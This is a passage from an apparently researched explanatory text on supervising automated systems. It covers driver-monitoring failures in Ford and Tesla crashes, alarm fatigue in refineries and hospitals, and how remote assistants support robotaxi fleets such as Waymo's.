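where i is the rate of interventions and k is the chance that one of them causes harm. The Tesla owners in Fridman's study disengaged Autopilot about once every six miles, or roughly 170,000 times per million miles. Most of those disengagements were surely routine, but if even one in 170,000 caused a crash, that would add one crash per million miles. Good estimates of k are hard to find.

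On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's Level 2 system. According to the preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), data from the car indicated that he overrode the system before the crash by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The speed limit was 30 miles an hour, and the road ended at a junction where traffic had to turn right. The car went straight on and crashed at more than 70 miles an hour.

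The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, the Associated Press reported in Fortune (2026). This is compatible with the preliminary findings, because the system can stay engaged while the driver's foot overrides its control of speed. The news report took the pedal data to suggest that the software was not to blame, which is a reasonable reading as far as the car's speed is concerned. But a driver who presses the accelerator by mistake while trying to brake can produce the same pedal data as one who means to speed up, and the preliminary findings do not say why this driver pressed it.

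The NTSB has not determined a probable cause and says it is still investigating all aspects of the crash. The US road-safety regulator has opened its own inquiry. The local news site Covering Katy reported that prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July, two weeks before the NTSB published its preliminary findings.

Carmakers are right to let the driver override the automation, because the driver is there to correct it. Regulation 157 also lets the driver override a Level 3 system at any time. A car could block full acceleration towards a house, but it would then have to determine when the driver is wrong, and it would sometimes stop a driver from accelerating out of danger.

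## Checking that the driver is watching

A Level 2 car relies on its driver to notice what the automation misses. Many carmakers therefore fit a driver monitoring system, which uses sensors and software to infer whether the driver is attentive, and warns or acts if not. These systems can't measure attention directly. Older ones measure the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel, and newer ones film the driver's face.

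### From a camera image to a warning

A steering-wheel system detects torque, the twisting force that hands put on the wheel, and the car warns the driver if it detects none for a set time. Torque is evidence that something is pulling on the wheel, but a driver can pull on it while reading a phone, and a hand resting evenly on it may produce no torque. On the trip that ended in a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes and detected the driver's torque for a total of 25 seconds, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

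A camera system checks more directly whether the driver is watching the road. The camera usually uses infrared light so that it can film the driver's face at night. Software finds the head and eyes in each image, estimates which way they point, and assigns the gaze to a zone. In the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E, the zones included the windscreen, the central touchscreen, the instrument display, the side windows and the footwells. The system counted drivers as attentive only when they looked at the windscreen.

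When the driver had looked away for five seconds without a break, the Mach-E displayed a warning, normally with a chime. (A driver who was looking at the instrument display got only a message there at first, and the chime came three seconds later.) If the driver still did not look up, the car added a continuous sound and a warning the driver could feel. Finally it braked, to about 6 miles an hour or to a stop. Some other makers also lock inattentive drivers out of the feature for a time.

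| Step | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Steering-wheel sensor | Something is pulling on the wheel | Whether the driver is looking at the road |
| Gaze estimate | Which way the eyes point | Whether the driver takes in what is there |
| Gaze zone | Whether that direction counts as the road | Whether an object is blocking the view |
| Timer | How long since the last look at the road | Whether that look was long enough to notice a hazard |
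| Warning | Whether the eyes or hands come back | Whether the driver resumes supervising |
| Slowing or lockout | The driver has not responded | Whether this is a safe place to stop |

Some drivers on Volvo's test track watched an obstacle approach and waited for the car to deal with it. Even a perfect gaze tracker would have classified many of them as watching the road.

Using more cameras gives the software more information about the driver. In *Driver-Net*, Rezaei and Azarmi (2025) filmed people in a driving simulator from the front, the side and over the shoulder. Their program used the position of the head, hands and body to classify each driver as ready or not ready to take over from a Level 3 car, with up to 95.8% accuracy.

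Even a program this accurate would raise many false alarms, because most drivers are probably ready most of the time. Suppose it is right 95.8% of the time for both ready and unready drivers, and that drivers are unready 5% of the time (an invented figure). It would correctly flag 4.8% of moments and wrongly flag 4.0%, so about 45% of its flags would be false. Few people would put up with so many false warnings, which gives carmakers a reason to choose lenient timers.

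### San Antonio

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a Honda CR-V that was stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was using BlueCruise, the company's Level 2 system, in hands-free mode and travelling at 74.7 miles an hour, where the limit was 70. The NTSB found no sign that either the Ford or its driver had braked or steered to avoid the crash.

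Ford designed the car's adaptive cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 miles an hour, because the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars and sudden braking for no reason is also dangerous. The owner's manual did not specifically mention this limit. Automatic emergency braking was on but did not detect a hazard. The driver was therefore the only remaining safeguard, and he had little reason to know that the car would not react.

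The road was lit, and he had a clear view of the Honda's position for about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds at his speed. He was also following directions on the central touchscreen to a charging station. The table combines the car's two records of his gaze with the distance to the Honda, assuming a steady speed.

| Time before impact | What happened | Distance to the Honda |
|---|---|---|
| 29 seconds | Warning to look at the road | About 970 metres |
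| 8 seconds | Second warning | 267 metres |
| 5.0 to 3.6 seconds | Looked at the touchscreen | 167 to 120 metres |
| 3.6 to 3.2 seconds | Looked at the road | 120 to 107 metres |
| 3.2 to 1.6 seconds | Looked at the touchscreen | 107 to 53 metres |
| 1.6 to 1.2 seconds | Looked at the road | 53 to 40 metres |
| 1.2 to 0.2 seconds | Looked at the touchscreen | 40 to 7 metres |
| Last 0.2 seconds | Looked at the road | 7 metres to impact |

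The second warning came early enough for the driver to stop. He had 267 metres, and on the earlier calculation, a driver at that speed who takes 2.5 seconds to start braking needs 163. By the first of his three short looks at the road, he had to start braking within about 1.2 seconds to stop in time. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

During those last five seconds, the monitor classed him as attentive with medium to high confidence. Each look at the touchscreen was shorter than the two-second maximum that NHTSA recommends, but together the looks took up four of the five seconds. The NTSB calculates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

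The Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the level at which Texas presumes impairment. That may be why he had stopped there, but investigators could not establish the reason.

### Philadelphia

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, another 2022 Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a Hyundai Elantra on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. The Elantra's driver had stopped in the left lane to help the driver of a disabled Toyota Prius. Both men died. The Ford was going at 72.4 miles an hour through roadworks with a limit of 45, and again neither the car nor its driver braked or steered.

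The Ford's driver, aged 23, had been drinking. Pennsylvania presumes impairment at an alcohol level of 0.08 grams per decilitre. A hospital test about three and a half hours after the crash gave a reading of 0.126. A separate laboratory test, on blood taken at an unrecorded time, gave 0.078 and also found cannabis.

The driver received one warning to look at the road, 26 seconds before the crash. For the last five seconds, the monitor recorded that she was looking at the windscreen and classed her as attentive with high confidence. But an image from the same camera two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark, straight-edged object near the top of the steering wheel. Investigators never obtained her phone, so the NTSB says only that she was probably using it.

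To find out whether the monitor could have missed a phone, investigators put another driver in the same position in a similar car. He held a phone at the top of the wheel, first upright and then sideways. Whenever he looked straight at it, the monitor recorded that he was looking through the windscreen and wrongly concluded that he was watching the road. It estimated the direction of his gaze well, and correctly classed looks just below the windscreen as off the road. But its camera sat on the steering column and faced him, so it could not see anything between the top of the wheel and the windscreen.

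The test is stronger evidence of this fault than the crash, because a driver in her condition might have crashed an ordinary car, and Ford had not designed the monitor to detect impairment. Speed also mattered. The NTSB found that the car's collision warning and emergency braking would have been more likely to help at 45 miles an hour.

### A timer that resets too easily

In San Antonio the fault was in the timer. A single look at the road of 0.2 seconds was normally enough to set it back to zero. If T is the longest look away that a monitor allows, and r is the look at the road that resets it, a driver can avoid every warning while looking away for this share of the time:

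share = T / (T + r)

With Ford's limit of five seconds and reset of 0.2 seconds, a driver can look away 96% of the time. Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, uses a limit of three seconds and a reset of two, so a driver who alternates the two can look away 60% of the time. That is still a lot, but two seconds is long enough to see that a car ahead isn't moving. Euro NCAP also tests for repeated short glances away from the road, and expects a monitor to detect when they add up to ten seconds within any 30.

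A stricter monitor would have warned the Ford's driver more often, but that might not have saved the Honda's driver. The Ford's driver had already had two warnings in half a minute and gone back to the touchscreen. Making drivers watch the road for longer before a warning stops looks more promising than reducing how long they can look away. If the second warning had continued until he had watched the road for two full seconds, he would have been looking towards the Honda while he still had room to stop, though nobody can say whether he would have understood what he saw.

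### What Ford knew, and its defence

Ford had tested drivers' understanding of such systems before it launched BlueCruise in 2021. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* describes two internal studies from documents Ford gave to NHTSA. In 2018, more than 40 people drove a Cadillac with Super Cruise, General Motors' rival system. A quarter wrongly believed the car would correct itself if its steering failed and it left its lane. About 80% did not notice the first warning to take the wheel, a flashing green light, though they noticed later ones.

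In 2019 Ford tested its own system on a Californian highway, where 60% of drivers had the same wrong belief about lane correction and 10% did not respond to the first prompts to take over. Ford says it later improved the graphics and messages, and that nearly everyone in its pre-launch tests understood the critical features after one drive. General Motors says the 2018 results do not reflect its current system.

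Although confusion among beginners is a real problem, it does not explain what happened in San Antonio, where the driver had bought the car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles. He knew the system well enough that better instructions would probably not have helped.

Before the NTSB published its findings, Ford responded to The Wall Street Journal by pointing to its eye-tracking camera and to more than half a billion miles of driving with the technology. It said the technology is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention. Tesla has made much the same claim for Autopilot, and in both cases the difficulty is ensuring that drivers do pay attention. The mileage is also hard to interpret without a reliable count of crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from NTSB investigators.

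The NTSB gives Ford some credit. Watching the driver's eyes is better than relying on torque alone, and Ford restricts hands-free driving to mapped motorways. It recommended that Ford's new cars:

- warn drivers about short distractions that add up over time;
- distinguish a look at the road from a look at an object in front of it;
- time the warnings so as to keep looks away short;
- require automatic emergency braking to be on during BlueCruise, and limit how far drivers can set the speed above the legal limit.

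The NTSB asked NHTSA to require similar monitoring in all new cars capable of Level 2 driving. The board cannot enforce its recommendations. In letters to Ford and the government on 14 April, it asked for replies within 90 days (NTSB, 2026). The recommendations to Ford cover only new vehicles, so they would not change Mach-Es already on the road.

### Tesla's recall and the sleeping drivers

In 2023 Tesla recalled about two million vehicles, nearly all its cars on American roads, to make sure drivers paid more attention when using Autopilot. The remedy was a software update. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it had worked.

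Three years after the recall, people are still making much the same complaint. NBC News found 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. In September 2026 Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, cited them in a letter to the US transportation secretary, as Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports. He asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards with the cabin camera obstructed or the driver wearing sunglasses or a hat.

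*Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật, mặc xe tự lái*, an article on the Vietnamese news site Soha, describes another complaint in the letter. When some Teslas detect drowsiness, they display a message telling the driver to stay focused while using Full Self-Driving. Krishnamoorthi argues that a tired driver could read this as advice to switch the system on. If so, the message would worsen a problem that the monitor had correctly detected.

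If genuine, the 43 videos show that Tesla's safeguards have not stopped every driver from falling asleep in a moving car. They cannot show how common this is, because some may be staged and drivers who sleep unfilmed are not counted. Tesla says Autopilot and Full Self-Driving require fully attentive drivers with their hands on the wheel. It did not immediately respond to questions about the letter.

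### Faults in driving and faults in supervision

NHTSA is also investigating how Full Self-Driving (Supervised) drives. In October 2025 it opened an inquiry covering 2.9 million vehicles, after more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes. It had opened a separate investigation in October 2024 into how the system drives in fog, sun glare and dust. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, an article on the consumer site CarComplaints, NHTSA opened the 2024 investigation after four crashes, including one in which a Tesla using the system struck and killed a pedestrian.

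In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the visibility investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. The investigation now covers 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that Tesla's system failed to detect poor visibility and did not alert drivers until just before impact. In several cases it lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla told the agency that a software update would have affected about a third of the crashes, but NHTSA has not accepted that the update fixes the problem.

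These complaints concern different parts of supervised autonomy, and a fix for one may do nothing for another.

| Complaint | Kind of fault | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The car breaks traffic laws | Driving | Better driving software |
| The car loses track of a vehicle in glare | Driving | Better sensing, or no operation in glare |
| The warning comes just before impact | Handover from car to driver | Earlier detection and warning |
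| The driver can fall asleep | Supervision | Better monitoring, then slowing or lockout |

In the earlier formula, f × m, a driving fault raises the failure rate f, and a supervision fault raises m, the chance of missing a failure. Tesla's insistence on attentive drivers addresses complaints about the car's driving only if m is low. Tesla has a better case on the late warnings, because a driver watching the road can see fog without being told. But the driver may not know how much fog the cameras can handle.

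(The Texas crash of June 2026, in which the driver apparently overrode the system, fits none of these categories.)

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through the Florida Keys with Autopilot on. He bent down to look for his phone, and the car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

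In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 33% of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee. It awarded about $43 million in compensation against Tesla and another $200 million in punitive damages. The Chinese technology outlet 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) gives these figures and describes a brief that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed in July 2026 to support an appeal. They want the appeal court to overturn the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. They say the trial court failed to apply Florida's legal cap, and that excessive awards discourage useful innovation.

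After the verdict, Tesla said that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of speed. In its appeal, it argues that his recklessness caused the crash, not a defect in the car (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The victims' side replies that the jury had enough evidence to find that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal is pending.

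The division of fault seems sensible even if the damages change. McGee was reaching for a phone while responsible for a moving car, and Tesla knew that drivers do this. Unlike the criminal case after the Tempe crash, this civil case let a jury divide the blame between the driver and the manufacturer.

### Rules in Europe and America

European carmakers face legal requirements for driver monitoring, and American ones mostly face ratings.

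| Rule or rating | Legal force | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 | Binding where countries apply it, including in the EU | Level 2 systems must monitor the driver's engagement and escalate their warnings |
| EU distraction-warning rule | Binding for all new cars since July 2026 | Cars must monitor gaze and warn distracted drivers, with or without automation |
| Euro NCAP's 2026 protocol | Voluntary, but affects the star rating | Long looks away, accumulated short ones, and phones held at the wheel |
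| IIHS ratings | Voluntary | Accuracy of eye and head tracking, detection of a phone-like object, resistance to cheating |
| US federal rules | No standard for driver monitoring | — |

The phone test in Euro NCAP's protocol includes a phone held at the top of the steering wheel, where the Philadelphia driver was holding the object. The NTSB says that IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other makers' systems. But IIHS gave its lowest grade to 11 of 14 systems, including BlueCruise, in its first round of ratings in 2024, so its favourable comparison is weak praise.

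Even under binding rules, outsiders may not be able to check how well a system works. Popa (2026) reports in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* that European approval of Full Self-Driving is based on a safety file that Tesla asked to keep sealed.

In 2020, the NTSB asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop a joint US standard for driver monitoring. NHTSA told the board in 2025 that SAE had shown little interest but that NHTSA had enough expertise to write a standard alone, and it presented early research results that November. The NTSB now wants NHTSA to go straight to a requirement, which seems reasonable given that Europe already has one. A standard would also need decent crash records. In the San Antonio crash, the main BlueCruise module recorded nothing, and investigators could not have established that the system was on in either crash without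 Ford's help.

### Do reminders change what drivers do?

Attention reminders change where drivers look in the short term, as they did on Volvo's test track, but their effect over weeks is less encouraging.

In a 2025 IIHS study cited by the NTSB, Mueller and colleagues studied drivers using Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system that required hands on the wheel. On average, drivers received an initial hands-off warning every 3.2 miles, or about every three minutes at 65 miles an hour. IIHS reported that drivers became quicker at responding before the warnings escalated, and that they adapted their behaviour to make room for distracting activities.

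In other words, drivers learned what the car would accept. If the car asks for a nudge of the wheel, a driver can nudge it and go back to a phone. The warning then works like a kitchen timer, reminding the driver when the next nudge is due. Fewer escalated warnings could therefore mean that drivers are supervising better or that they have become better at satisfying the monitor, and the count of warnings alone cannot distinguish the two. (Some of the warnings were probably unfair, since a torque sensor can miss a hand that is resting on the wheel.)

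Owners' beliefs about their cars may matter as much as the reminders. In a 2024 survey by Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, also cited by the NTSB, the share of owners comfortable treating their Level 2 car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% across three manufacturers. Owners who were more comfortable with this also reported doing more things other than driving. The survey cannot show whether the comfort or the habits came first, and owners may have under-reported habits they knew were unsafe.

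Gaze monitoring is harder to satisfy without looking up, but glancing at the road can become as habitual as nudging the wheel. It would be better to judge a reminder by how long the driver keeps watching the road after it. In San Antonio, the driver was looking at the touchscreen again within three seconds of his last warning. One of Ford's programmes already collects some of the data needed, recording when warnings occur and when drivers' eyes return to the road.

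## Answering alarms and requests from many machines

Driver monitoring is meant to keep a person watching. The alternative is to let the person do something else until a machine alerts them, with an alarm in a control room or a message from a stopped robotaxi. The person then doesn't have to watch through long, uneventful periods and can look after many machines at once.

Relying on a machine to call for help only works if it can detect its own trouble. The Mustang in San Antonio did not warn its driver about the stopped Honda, because its systems had not detected a hazard. The calls also have to be worth answering, which is hard to achieve when faults are rare.

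### Why most alarms about rare faults are false

Suppose a machine has a fault on one check in 1,000. Its alarm detects 95% of faults, but also goes off on 5% of checks without a fault. In 100,000 checks there are 100 faults, and the alarm detects 95 of them. It also goes off on 4,995 of the 99,900 checks without a fault. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or about 1.9%, are real.

If p is the share of checks with a fault, H the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

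share of alarms that are real = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

Detecting every fault would raise the share only from 1.9% to 2.0%. The share depends mostly on F, because so many more checks are made without a fault than with one. Engineers can lower F by setting the alarm to require stronger evidence, but the same sensor then misses more faults. The table uses the signal detection model from earlier and keeps the sensor's sensitivity (d') at 3.29.

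| Evidence the alarm needs | False-alarm rate | Faults detected | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5% | 95% | 1.9% |
| Moderate | 1% | 83% | 7.7% |
| Strong | 0.1% | 58% | 37% |

Even in the last row, most alarms are false, and the alarm now misses more than four faults in ten. Better sensors would improve both figures. So would adding a second sensor of the same quality and sounding the alarm only when both signal a fault. The pair would detect 90% of faults, and 27% of alarms would be real. But that calculation assumes that the sensors' errors are independent, and fog or a power dip may well cause errors in both.

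People soon learn how often an alarm is right. In an experiment published in 1995, James Bliss and colleagues gave students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were real 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten students roughly matched their responses to those odds, answering more of the alarms when more of them were real. Someone who did the same with the 1.9% alarm would ignore about 98 in every 100, including nearly all the real ones. (That goes well beyond the range Bliss tested.)

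Ignoring an alarm is almost the opposite of automation complacency, because the person trusts the machine too little, but the fault goes unnoticed either way. Ignoring alarms can also be sensible. If only 1.9% of alarms signal a real fault, a person has to answer about 54 to find one, which is worth doing if the fault is a fire but probably not if it is a paper jam.

### Milford Haven and alarm floods

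On the morning of 24 July 1994, a thunderstorm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Lightning started a fire in one unit, and the operators struggled to keep another running. A valve in that unit had stuck shut, but the control system showed it as open, so liquid kept flowing into a vessel that could not drain. Roughly five hours after the first disturbance, about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. Twenty-six people had minor injuries.

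Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, an average of one every 2.4 seconds. Much of the plant really was in trouble, so these were not mainly false alarms in the earlier sense. The operators could not pick out the few that mattered, and the control system gave most of them a high priority. Fewer alarms would not have been enough, because the displays gave no good overview of what was flowing in and out, and one showed the valve's state incorrectly.

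The accident helped prompt EEMUA 191, a guide to alarm systems that a British-based association of industrial equipment users first published in 1999. It assesses a control room by the average number of alarms each operator receives during normal operation.

| Average alarm rate per operator | Judgement in EEMUA 191 |
|---|---|
| More than one a minute | Very likely to be unacceptable |
| One every two minutes | Likely to be too demanding |
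| One every five minutes | Manageable |
| Less than one every ten minutes | Very likely to be acceptable |

According to the guide, operators can manage up to ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset, but more than 100 would probably make them abandon the alarm system. The rate at Milford Haven was about 250 per ten minutes.

ISA-18.2, an American standard from 2009, sets similar limits. It defines an alarm as a signal that requires a timely response from the operator, so messages that only provide information do not count. Under the standard, a flood begins when an operator receives ten alarms in ten minutes, and floods should take up less than 1% of the time. Both documents rest more on industrial experience than on controlled experiments, so the exact thresholds are debatable.

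A plant with a low average alarm rate may also be quiet for months and then produce hundreds of alarms in one morning because of a storm. Engineers can program the system to silence alarms that follow from a known failure, such as a low-flow alarm on a pump that has already stopped, but this may also silence an alarm about a new fault in the same equipment.

### Alarms in intensive care

Hospitals have the best measurements of how people treat alarms that are usually wrong. Barbara Drew and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days in 2013. The monitors of 461 patients sounded 381,560 alarms, or 187 per bed per day. Specialist nurses reviewed 12,671 alarms that signalled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false.

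At that rate, a nurse with two patients hears an alarm about every four minutes, day and night. By the standards of EEMUA 191, that is close to the most that someone whose main job is answering alarms can manage, and a nurse has plenty of other work.

To see how nurses respond to alarms, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours at an American children's hospital. They classed an alarm as actionable if it was correct and the patient needed treatment or a consultation. In intensive care, 87.1% of the alarms about patients' conditions were not actionable, compared with 99.0% on the ordinary ward. The more non-actionable alarms a patient had produced in the previous two hours, the longer nurses took to respond to the next one.

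Alarm fatigue, the tendency to respond less after many useless alarms, would produce this pattern. But the alarm rates were not randomly assigned, and a nurse who has checked a restless child several times may have good reason to think the next alarm is another loose sensor.

The same group's larger ward study, published in 2017, supports both readings. Only 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable, and nurses typically took about ten minutes to respond. They took just over one minute when the alarm signalled a potentially lethal heart rhythm, so they were not ignoring every alarm. But response times grew by about 15% with each hour of the shift, which is harder to explain as good judgement. Neither study shows how often a slow response harmed a patient, and measuring that would take a very large study because so few alarms are actionable.

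### How a robotaxi asks for help

A driverless taxi's remote assistant is on call in much the same way, but the vehicle usually sends a specific question instead of an alarm. In early 2026, seven companies described their arrangements in letters to US Senator Edward Markey.

In Motional's example, a car encounters unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, stops safely and proposes a plan to the assistant. The assistant approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked area. Motional's assistants can see through the car's outside cameras and sensors but can't see the cabin. Zoox's assistants can also hear what the car's microphones pick up and see what the car is about to do.

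May Mobility says its vehicles' software can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion, and Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless lorries, says that if nobody answers, the vehicle makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway. This fits Bainbridge's rule, because the person is supposed to have time to think.

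Waymo's cars send requests even when they could confidently carry on. According to Waymo's letter, an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the car resolves the vast majority of its questions before the assistant replies. Most requests therefore turn out not to need a person. On a normal day this does little harm, because answering requests is the assistant's whole job.

Assistants also respond to crashes. NTSB investigators found that when a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, an assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The child had minor injuries.

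*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on the letters, raises concerns about latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and assistant. The average one-way figures range from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo reports 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines, where about half its assistants work. But if a person takes several seconds to read the question and reply, an extra tenth of a second makes little difference. Latency matters much more when someone is driving the car remotely.

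### Remote drivers and safety monitors

News reports often mix up three jobs that fail in different ways.

| | Remote assistant | Remote driver | Safety monitor in the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| When they work | After a request | After taking control | Throughout the trip |
| What they can do | Answer a question, approve or suggest a path | Steer, accelerate and brake | Stop the car or take over |
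| Likely weakness | Has not seen the situation develop | Depends on a video link and cannot feel the car move | Attention fades when nothing happens |

The test operator in Tempe was a safety monitor. Tesla has used all three roles. It told California regulators that its robotaxi service relies on drivers in the cars and remote operators in the United States, as Thubron reports in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team*.

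Tesla told Markey in a letter that its remote operators may drive a car as a last resort. They can take over only when the car is moving at no more than 2 miles an hour, and can then drive it at up to 10. At 10 miles an hour a car covers about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, compared with 4 metres at 30 miles an hour, so the limit reduces the danger from a slow connection.

Self-driving cars have crashed while remote operators were driving them. In July 2025, a Tesla in Austin, Texas, would not move forward, and its safety monitor asked for support. A remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left and drove over the kerb into a metal fence at 8 miles an hour. In January 2026, another remote operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 miles an hour. Electrek (2026) describes both crashes and a third in Houston, for which Tesla's official report also listed a remote driver.

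Both Austin cars had a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Having a second person did not prevent either crash. Each person may have expected the other to brake, though this is only a guess. The low speeds kept the damage small.

Waymo says it has never used remote driving. Its specially trained staff can use a tool to prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but the company says it has used this tool only in training.

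### A wrong answer in Austin

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and Texas law requires drivers to wait. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus.

Nobody was hurt, and five human drivers also passed the bus, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A month earlier, Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update after a series of similar incidents in the city. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

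The car had done the right thing until a person intervened, so this was the kind of failure that i × k represents in the earlier formula for harm. All seven companies say their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and Markey's office argues that this incident casts doubt on the claim. The doubt is justified, but more for some kinds of advice than for others. A car can check a suggested path against its sensor data and reject one that would hit a cyclist. Rejecting a wrong answer to a factual question is much harder, because the car sent the question when it couldn't confidently determine the answer itself.

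The location of Waymo's overseas staff cannot explain this mistake, because the assistant was in Michigan. A likelier difficulty is haste, since assistants typically answer within seconds. Waymo measures its assistants on both correctness and handling time, and those two goals can conflict. (Whether time pressure played any part here is unknown.)

In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2026) argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers, whatever the companies call them, and that the test should be whether the car and assistant together are safe enough. He is right about the test, but calling assistants drivers is less helpful. It hides the difference between someone who gives a wrong answer and someone who steers into a fence, and those mistakes need different remedies.

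### How many machines one person can serve

Robotics researchers estimate how many machines one person can look after with a measure called fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with it, including the time to understand the problem. If a robotaxi runs for two hours between calls and each call takes two minutes, fan-out, the number of machines one person can handle, is 120/2 + 1, or 61. While the person helps one car, the other 60 drive themselves.

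That would require the cars to call in perfect rotation. Real calls come at irregular times, so sometimes nobody needs help and sometimes three cars need it at once. The simplest model of a queue has one assistant, calls that arrive at random, and calls of varying length that average s minutes. If the assistant is busy for a share ρ of the time, then

average wait = s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

With 30 cars, the assistant gets 15 calls an hour and is busy half the time, so the average wait is two minutes.

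| Cars per assistant | Share of time busy | Average wait | Calls that wait over five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 2 minutes | 14% |
| 48 | 80% | 8 minutes | 49% |
| 54 | 90% | 18 minutes | 70% |
| 60 | 100% | Grows without limit | All, eventually |

Increasing the number of cars by 60%, from 30 to 48, makes the wait four times as long. (The model overstates the longest waits, because a car already waiting does not call again.) The practical limit is therefore well below 61 cars, and depends on how long a stopped car can stay where it is safely and without inconveniencing others.

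Companies do report ratios close to these. In February, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars each (Waymo, 2026). The Chinese company WeRide reported 40 cars per assistant for 2025, up from 10 a year earlier, although in Saudi Arabia it has three cars per assistant. Its rival Pony AI has 20. The Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen treats the ratio as a rough sign of how mature the technology is (*40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride*, 2026).

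The ratio is a very rough sign because it doesn't show how often cars call, and all seven companies refused to give Markey's office that figure. Waymo's fleet drives about four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour an assistant is on duty. If each call took one minute, assistants could answer at most about one call every six miles, though the true rate could be far lower.

Waymo argues that the number of requests is not a useful measure because the cars resolve most of them without help. This is a fair objection to counting every request, but it doesn't justify withholding how often an assistant's answer changed what a car did.

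Cars wait much less when assistants share the calls. Under the same assumptions, one assistant with 43 cars would keep them waiting for an average of five minutes. If 70 assistants share 3,000 cars, as Waymo's do, fewer than 1% of calls have to wait, because somebody is nearly always free. On an ordinary day, 43 cars per assistant may therefore be adequate, as long as the cars call independently of one another.

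### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human assistant to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the requests came in a spike, and the backlog delayed replies and added to the congestion.

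The county's transport authority, SFCTA, describes a worse disruption, in which more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

The queue model shows how this can happen to a fleet that normally copes well. If 1,500 cars call at about the same time and each call takes two minutes, 70 assistants need about 43 minutes to answer them all, even if no other city needs help. One event had set off most of the calls, as at Milford Haven. A company that staffs for its average day will have too few assistants when many cars meet the same problem at once.

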